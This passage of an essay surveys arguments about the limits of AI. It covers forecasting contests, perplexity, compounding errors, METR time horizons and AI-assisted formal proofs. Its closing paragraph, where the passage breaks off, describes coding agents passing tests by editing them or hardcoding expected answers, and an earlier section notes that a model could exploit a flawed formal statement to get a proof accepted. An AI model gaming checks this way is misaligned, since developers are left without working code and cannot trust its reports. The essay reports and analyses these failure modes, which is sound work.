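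Past regularities don't guarantee future ones. This is the problem of induction, and people have no better solution to it than machines do. The theorem applies to brains as much as to neural networks, so it doesn't imply that either can learn something the other can't.

### The infinite choice barrier

Schlereth (2025) combines several limits of this kind into a claimed proof, called the infinite choice barrier, that algorithmic AGI is impossible. It starts from the plausible observation that hard decisions often require changing the terms of the problem, as when an adviser to a failing newspaper notices that its building is worth more than its business. Schlereth argues that people can do this, while an algorithm keeps computing within the terms it started with. The formal claim is that for any program and any margin of error, there is some problem on which the program's answer falls short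 of the best one by at least that margin.

The argument for this claim uses Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting problem. The theorem implies that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program always gives nearly optimal answers. Schlereth infers that no program always gives such answers. This doesn't follow. It is easy to write a program that prints 0 for every input, even though no program can decide in general whether a given program does so.

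The formal claim is true for some sets of problems, such as all questions about whether programs halt, but people fail on many of those too. People also can't always tell whether they have framed a problem well. They usually notice when an approach isn't working and try another, which a program can also do.

Schlereth also argues that a system with a fixed set of symbols can't create new concepts, so an AI trained only on Newton's physics could never arrive at relativity. But new concepts don't require new symbols. Einstein set out relativity in ordinary German and existing mathematical notation, and a computer can store his paper as zeros and ones. Whether a particular system would have discovered the theory is an empirical question.

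The next step concerns heavy-tailed outcomes, where rare extreme values are so large that they dominate the average, as in losses from disasters. Schlereth describes them by p(x) ~ x^(−α) with α no greater than 1, and says that the mean and the entropy (the average uncertainty about the outcome) then diverge, so that learning breaks down. The formula has two possible readings:

- If p(x) is a density, meaning the probability per unit of x, no such distribution exists. The total probability has to be 1, but the area under 1/x is already 6.9 between 1 and 1,000, and it grows without limit.
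- If x^(−α) is instead the probability of exceeding x, the distribution exists and its mean is infinite, but its entropy is finite. For example, suppose an outcome is at least n with probability 1/n, for every whole number n. The entropy is just under 3 bits, slightly less than for one roll of an eight-sided die.

Some distributions do have infinite entropy, but their tails are heavier than those of any power law.

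An infinite or undefined mean doesn't prevent learning either. Suppose a lighthouse one kilometre off a long, straight coast sends out flashes in random directions. The points where they strike the coast follow a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. If a learner estimates the point opposite the lighthouse by averaging these positions, the result is no more reliable than a single flash, however many are averaged, and it misses by more than a kilometre half the time. But if the learner uses the median of 10,000 flashes, the estimate typically misses by only about 16 metres.

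The median doesn't help an insurer who has to pay the total cost of all disasters, so heavy tails can be a serious problem, though human insurers face it too.

*AGI is Mathematically Impossible 2*, which Schlereth posted under the Hacker News username ICBTheory, adds that more information increases uncertainty in these cases because meaning keeps multiplying. A single fact can increase uncertainty, as when a medical test reveals a possibility the doctor had not considered. On average, though, information about an outcome never increases its entropy, provided the entropy is finite to begin with. If the test adds new possibilities to the doctor's list, the doctor was too confident before.

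The last step relies on Gregory Chaitin's theorem that a formal system can't prove, beyond some limit, that a string has no shorter description. Schlereth concludes that algorithms can't recognise insights that go beyond their frame. But scientific insights often supply a shorter description, as Newton's laws did for tables of planetary positions. Anyone can check such a description by calculating the positions from it, even where Chaitin's theorem rules out a proof that no shorter one exists.

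Schlereth has also published a version of the argument for the proof checker Coq, but no proof checker can confirm that the argument's assumptions describe real intelligence.

### Forecasting contests

Unlike these theorems, forecasting contests provide some evidence of how predictable real events are and how programs compare with people at predicting them. The questions are about future events, such as whether a company will file to go public by a certain date, so the answers can't have been in a model's training data.

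The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs built around language models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative number means the professionals did better.

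| Season | Bot team's score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. If the two teams had equal skill, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The result doesn't prove equal skill, though, because scores vary widely from question to question. Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot. Choosing good bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

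Other tests also indicate that the gap has nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports on a benchmark that compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that it is unclear how well this performance carries over to other kinds. One other kind is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasts of this kind are hard to test because only one of the two election results will happen.

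Systems built with current methods now predict human affairs about as well as professionals do, and both face the same open environment. Landgrebe and Smith could rightly say that such forecasts remain very inaccurate, but this is true of the professionals' forecasts too.

### Whether predicting text measures ability

Solomonoff's method treats prediction as the core of learning, and developers still begin by training language models to predict text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using how well models predict text as a shared measure of AI progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. Training a predictor is equivalent to training a compressor, because good predictions can be used to give likely words short codes.

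Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss on text. A model with a perplexity of 7 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law, Chinchilla's perplexity is about 7.2 and the lowest possible perplexity is about 6.2. Under this law, halving the loss due to limited model size takes 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the loss due to limited data takes 6.7 times as much text. Doing both would take about 49 times as much computation and reduce perplexity only from 7.2 to 6.7.

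If ability followed perplexity closely, such small gains would suggest that current methods are near their limit. The two are related in models that have only been pretrained. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well on various tasks, if they had the same design and training text. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, so a small reduction in loss could bring a new ability.

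Training after pretraining weakens the relationship between prediction and capability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that, in OpenAI's figures, perplexity improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became much more capable. It attributes nearly all of that progress to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The post also warns that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which may have distorted the comparison. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

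In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress happens without better text prediction. Among open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov says the figure may not apply to the leading companies' closed models.

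Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

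In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that companies could also game the measure. For example, a model that never uses the letter Z would give zero probability to some words that occur in ordinary text. Its perplexity on that text would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. They also report that Pachocki acknowledges nobody knows where the floor is.

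Even a model that reached the floor on prediction error would predict text only as well as the available information allows. Given a student's half-finished proof, it would have to assign some probability to the mistakes that students make. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the model for finishing the proof correctly, which may make it better at mathematics but worse at predicting what students write.

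## Whether small errors ruin long tasks

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Researchers call such models autoregressive. Even a very good model occasionally picks a wrong token, and it is more likely to do so somewhere in a long answer. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, began arguing in 2023 that this makes the approach a dead end. In September 2025 he was still saying at a New York University seminar that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

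The argument needs one line of algebra. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer off every path that leads to a correct one. An answer of n tokens is correct only if no token does this, so

probability of a correct answer = (1 − e)^n

If each step is 99 percent accurate, a 100-step answer has about a 37 percent chance of being right, and a 1,000-step answer has about one chance in 23,000. LeCun wrote that training can reduce the chance of error at each step but can't eliminate the problem, so developers need fluent models that are not autoregressive. The Japanese notes *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduce his post.

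### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems behave that way. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally risky, and that mistakes are never corrected. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman then asked whether training might pull a model back toward the truth after a mistake.

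Errors are much more likely at some tokens than at others. Most tokens in an answer finish a word or a stock phrase and are almost never wrong. If only ten of 1,000 tokens involve a difficult choice, and the model gets each of those right 99 percent of the time, the whole answer is right about 90 percent of the time.

The assumption that mistakes are never repaired matters most. It fits a model that must give its final answer without revising it, but not one that first writes out a chain of thought. Such a model can write that 7 × 8 is 54, detect that a later total looks wrong, and redo the calculation, so its final answer can be correct even though its text contains a mistake.

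A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and gets the right answer half the time would need an error rate, e, below 0.007 percent per token if it could not correct any mistakes. This calculation doesn't show whether such a model rarely makes mistakes or often corrects them, because some value of e fits any success rate. It can predict success rates only if someone measures e and shows that it stays the same as answers get longer.

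### Repairing errors by voting

Suppose a system attempts every step three times and takes the majority answer. The vote fails only if at least two attempts are wrong, which happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, where e is the error rate per attempt. If e is 1 percent, the error rate per step falls to about 0.03 percent, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises from one in 23,000 to about 74 percent. With five attempts per step, the chance is 99 percent.

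LeCun is right that this never brings the error to zero. In a task of a million steps, five attempts per step would almost certainly fail, while seven would succeed about 71 percent of the time. But the number of attempts needed per step grows far more slowly than the number of steps.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a more economical kind of vote. Their system keeps asking for answers to a step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong ones agree, the right answer wins with probability

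1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At 99 percent accuracy and a lead of four votes, the system makes a mistake about once in 96 million steps and needs only slightly more than four answers per step on average. A lead of six would be enough for a billion steps.

Ordinary computing depends on the same principle. Bits flip by accident in memory and in transmission, but Meyerson and colleagues note that error correction lets programmers ignore these errors.

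The benefit of voting depends on the attempts failing independently. If a model's 1 percent error rate came entirely from one kind of step that it always gets wrong, every attempt at that step would give the same wrong answer, and success over 100 steps would stay at 37 percent however many votes the system took. On steps that a model gets wrong more often than right, voting makes the error more likely.

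### Experiments with long procedures

Meyerson and colleagues tested their system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. Earlier experiments had found that leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves, but almost always failed with more.

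The new system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Each call to a language model produced one move and received only the information needed for that move. The system chose each move by vote and discarded any response in the wrong format, on the theory that its move was probably wrong too. Discarding these responses also helps reduce shared mistakes. Relatively small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

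The result refutes the claim that an autoregressive model's errors must ruin any sufficiently long task, but it is more limited as evidence about intelligence. Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance what counted as a step, and their method requires the right answer to be at least as likely as any wrong one. They acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code also solve the puzzle, though their aim was to test whether language models could carry out a long procedure. Few projects come already divided into a million small steps, and how to divide one automatically is, in their words, an "open question".

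Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models without voting. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named some of the words at every turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models handled the first turn perfectly but later lost track of the total. Larger models usually kept track for longer.

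Small gains in accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right and doesn't correct its mistakes has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing 693, about ten times as many. On an ordinary test, the same improvement would be less than one percentage point and would look like stagnation.

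Sinha and colleagues also found that earlier errors made later ones more likely, contrary to LeCun's assumption that errors are independent. When they filled the earlier turns with wrong totals, models made more new mistakes than they did after a correct history. Using larger models did not fix this, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. The task is artificial, since anyone who needed the total would use a calculator, but it isolates the effect of earlier errors.

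A longer task can make a step harder even before the model has made a mistake. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two open reasoning models the same problems at two lengths, one twice the other, and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version. The longer lists of data in the prompt apparently caused more of the drop than the request for extra steps did. This supports Meyerson and colleagues' decision to show each model call only the information it needed.

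### METR's time horizon

The experiments described so far used procedures with known steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on software tasks that nobody has divided up for them. Its main measure is the time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals to do the tasks, runs an agent six times on each one, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

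*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model in its first results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

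The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the estimated horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those task times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

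Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. If they are right, agents have been making fewer errors and also correcting more of them. LeCun's formula includes the rate of errors but not their correction.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, developed the compounding argument in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing, called the hazard rate in survival analysis, during each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent's chance of success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its half-life is its 50 percent horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

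The model makes it possible to calculate the horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = (50 percent horizon) × ln p / ln 0.5

On this basis, an agent with a 27-hour half-life can sometimes do more than three days of a professional's work, but it would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 8.7 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

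METR also measures horizons at 80 percent, so this part of the prediction can be tested. The table uses METR's figures for three 2025 models, which Ord and tdo (2025) report in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon if the hazard is constant | 80 percent horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
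| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

Ord thought the first of these gaps was within the margin of error, but all three are in the same direction. If GPT-5's ratio held for an agent with a 27-hour horizon, that agent's 80 percent horizon would be about five hours instead of 8.7 hours.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts another researcher's finding that a Weibull curve fits better. This curve has an extra parameter, k, which equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is smaller if the hazard falls as the task proceeds. For AI agents k was around 0.6, which means more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones than a constant hazard would produce. With k at 0.6, an agent that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would complete 54-hour tasks 35 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent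 under a constant hazard. But it would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks shorter than a minute and a half.

Nobody has measured that last figure. METR says measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Ord points out that the curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

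### Why some tasks fail every time

A falling hazard suggests that agents recover from trouble, or at least become less likely to fail once they are well into a task. It may instead reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks. If half of all tasks had a half-life of 100 hours and the other half had a half-life of one hour, an agent would complete 75 percent of one-hour tasks, 47 percent of ten-hour tasks and 44 percent of 20-hour tasks. Failures would almost stop after the first few hours because the agent would already have failed nearly all the hard tasks, even though the hazard within each task stayed constant.

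Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proves that a success curve like those fitted to the agents can arise even if the hazard rises within every task. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish between the explanations, but only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be on their own. This assumption failed in Zhao's experiments.

METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and found that it succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian showing that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if runs were independent.

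This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent has the same small chance of error at each step. If it did, it should sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at tasks of similar length. Many of the failures look more like gaps in ability. An agent that lacks some piece of knowledge will lack it on every attempt, so repeating the whole task and taking a vote would help little.

A constant hazard doesn't fit people's results either. Ord notes that in METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of those that take 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would predict about 0.4 percent (Ord's paper gives 6.25 percent, apparently by mistake). People may be better at repairing their mistakes, or the figures may mix stronger and weaker workers, which would produce the same pattern.

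### Reliability outside the tests

METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, since they are self-contained and a program can score them. Results from inside the companies are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents working without help completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

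Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too optimistic. Naam's ratios imply that the 80 percent horizon in real use was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam compares these with a figure of 26.7 hours, which was extrapolated from another index, not measured by METR. This exaggerates the contrast, although 12 minutes is still very short.

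Compounding errors are probably not the main reason. Success rates of 79 percent on one kind of work and 25 percent on another suggest that the type of task matters at least as much as its length. METR's November update also supports this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Voting among several attempts can't correct mistakes in this kind of work if every attempt reflects the same poor judgement.

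LeCun's formula holds for any system, human or artificial, that has a fixed chance at each step of making an error it can't repair. It has held up poorly as an argument against autoregressive models. In 20 months, the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate rose from about an hour of skilled work to more than three working days, and a system built from such models took more than a million steps without a mistake.

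Reliability is still a concern because an employer who needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 can't tell how long a task it can safely take on. Estimates for a 27-hour agent range from about a minute to nearly half an hour. If the hazard were roughly constant and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the 99 percent horizon would take about 22 months to reach 27 hours. More attempts by the same model will remove random errors, but the mistakes it makes every time will remain until something that doesn't share them checks the work.

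## Whether checking can make unreliable answers certain

Developers now pair language models with proof checkers such as Lean, which don't make the same mistakes. The model proposes proofs, and the developers keep only those the checker accepts. György and colleagues granted that the model's errors only slow down the search in such a system. Although each of the model's outputs is still right only with some probability, a proof that has passed the check is no longer an approximation.

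### The arithmetic of trying and checking

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a certain theorem on each attempt. The chance that 5,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3 percent. If the checker is sound (it never accepts a false proof), it rejects all the failed attempts. Majority voting wouldn't work here, because it needs the right answer to be more common than any wrong one.

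Even with a checker, the model still has to be good at choosing steps. If each step of a 50-step proof allows 100 choices and only one is right, a program that chooses at random finds the proof about once in 10^100 attempts. A model that picks the right step 87 percent of the time finds it about once in 1,000. No number of attempts will succeed if the proof requires an idea that the model never produces, or if the statement is one of those that have no proof.

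The checker's soundness matters most when the model is weak. The table shows how many accepted answers are wrong if the checker sometimes passes a wrong one.

| Bad answers that the checker passes | Accepted answers that are wrong, if the model is right once in 1,000 attempts | Accepted answers that are wrong, if the model is right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 percent | 0.01 percent |
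| 1 in 1,000 | 50 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 91 percent | 1 percent |

A set of tests that misses one faulty program in 100 is good enough for checking a model that is usually right. It is nearly useless for sifting thousands of bad attempts, because about ten in every thousand faulty programs will pass, and these may outnumber the correct ones.

Proof checkers come very close to the top row because their task is simple. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the definition of a proof that the mathematician David Hilbert gave about a century ago, as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "if A, then B". A program can check every line this way, however hard the lines were to find. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean leaves the checking to a small core program and can export proofs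 for other checkers to examine independently.

Measured success rates on open problems are low, so it matters that a checker can identify the correct answers. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, reports on an agent that solved 9 of 353 open problems of Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic agent that alternated between generating and checking solved the same Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest ones. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 harder problems and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent, and the other four solved none. With a checker to identify the successes, even a 97 percent failure rate costs only money.

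### New theorems and checked versions of old ones

The contributions of people and machines to the mathematical results of 2026 varied widely. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which set a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI first sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who checked it and wrote a 19-page companion paper. In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided ChatGPT in producing a complete version of the proof in Lean.

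The Jacobian conjecture held that if a map moves points according to polynomial formulas and stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. In July, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, published a counterexample in three dimensions and said that Claude Fable 5 had found it. A reader can confirm the counterexample with ordinary algebra, by working out the stretching factor and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that the people involved in such discoveries have not published their prompts, so nobody else can tell how far human insight steered the search.

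People had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups before AI translated the proofs into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete checked proof of Fermat's theorem in 11 days. The classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. According to Scientific American, the human proof takes up some 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, produced a checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The two projects show that the combined system can be more careful than generations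 of expert readers, though they show little about discovery.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a theorem about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The determinant adds up certain products of the entries, some with a minus sign, and a computer can find it quickly. The permanent adds up the same products without the minus signs, and according to the theorem, no method can compute it with only polynomially many additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with Lean versions.

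Three days earlier, Alpöge had released a proof, produced jointly with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes can differ from its estimate. According to the account summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem and steered the work toward a setting that might let him combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that Alpöge published only a four-page note and the code, not a paper. At 50 lines to a page, the code would fill 340,000 pages, so nobody could have refereed it in the traditional way.

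Some mathematicians already refuse to publish a proof until software has finished checking it. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that in September Tristan Buckmaster announced three results on the equations of fluid motion, all with proofs checked in Lean, and held back a fourth because its check was incomplete.

### Searching and recombining

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides a partial test of one objection to these results, that AI only searches through possibilities and recombines techniques people invented. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Problems near the top of this list can't have stayed open because they were obscure,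 which is the explanation Quattrociocchi and colleagues had suggested for the problems AI solves.

If AI were mainly a fast searcher, it should do best at problems that a single counterexample can settle. In August the mathematician Timothy Gowers noticed that almost all the most famous problems solved by AI had been settled this way. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, also warned that it is hard to pin down what counts as finding a counterexample. For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some point is a sum of three primes. One could describe that point as a counterexample to the claim that exceptions never run out, but nobody would say that Vinogradov's achievement was to find a number.

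The pattern did not last. In October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classified only 78 of them, or 21 percent, as counterexamples. In djbinder's count of the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

These counts test the claim about search better than the claim about recombination, because a proof of a famous theorem may use only familiar tools. Someone has to read the proofs to find out. One of the October results was a proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the distribution of primes, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. Leech and colleagues note that the paper introduces a new sieve (a method for counting primes) but describes its own contribution as making two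 existing methods of comparison compatible. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. He still calls those solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), and recalls a common saying that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks that they reuse.

Other proofs look less familiar. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked for years toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast programs can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her first impression that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also found OpenAI's paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it.

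The claim that AI recombines known techniques is right about some of the proofs and doubtful about others. It is also a weaker criticism than critics want it to be, because every formal proof recombines a few rules and most human proofs join ideas that somebody had before. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Tao's view that a model's work on such proofs ranges from repeating a solution in its training data to combining known results in ways that amount to real research.

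A more defensible version of the claim concerns the choice of problems. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, writes that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Counts of solved problems don't measure this ability, because people chose all the problems. There is some evidence against the claim, although it is a single result and far from a research programme. In August, according to Anthropic, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but produced a related result that nobody had asked for, offered to write it up, and recommended that a number theorist validate it.

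Aaronson adds that when OpenAI released its results, humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. A checker can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone see why. Explaining why is also part of a mathematician's job, and Moshkovitz's complaints suggest that the model did this badly.

### What a checked proof guarantees

A checker verifies the statement it is given, which may differ from the one its users intended. In Lean, for instance, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that some natural number n below 5 satisfies n − 5 = 0, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A model that searches extensively for any proof the checker will accept may find one that exploits such an error in the statement.

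The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows how much care it takes to rule this out. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. They then ran several checkers, written in different programming languages, on an export containing only the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound, an assumption on which nearly all of mathematics already relies.

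Most results get less attention. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking that match is still much less work than reading the proofs. The paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, while its formal statement is nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. For an earlier OpenAI release, noze counts 12 statements to compare instead of 249 pages to read.

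### Proofs about software

Lean can also check proofs about programs. De Moura reports that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated the compression library zlib into Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, which cover only selected inputs, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

Compression is a favourable case because its main requirement, that decompressing a compressed file must return the original, fits on one line. Requirements are easy to get wrong even for simple programs. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that a list-sorting program's output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the developer must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Nobody could write down everything that staff and patients expect of a hospital's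 appointment system.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote the proofs, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. By comparison, verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years.

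The guarantees are real but narrow. One establishes that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, but it covers only single-threaded programs and inputs up to a set size. It would also hold for a program that never crashed but always gave the wrong answer. Proofs like this can remove whole classes of security holes, but they don't establish that the software does what its users need.

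### Passing a test without doing the task

Most software has no formal proof of correctness, so developers train and evaluate coding agents with tests, which are much easier to cheat on than proofs. An agent that has to make a failing test pass can fix the fault, but it can also edit the test or write code that returns the expected answer just for that case.

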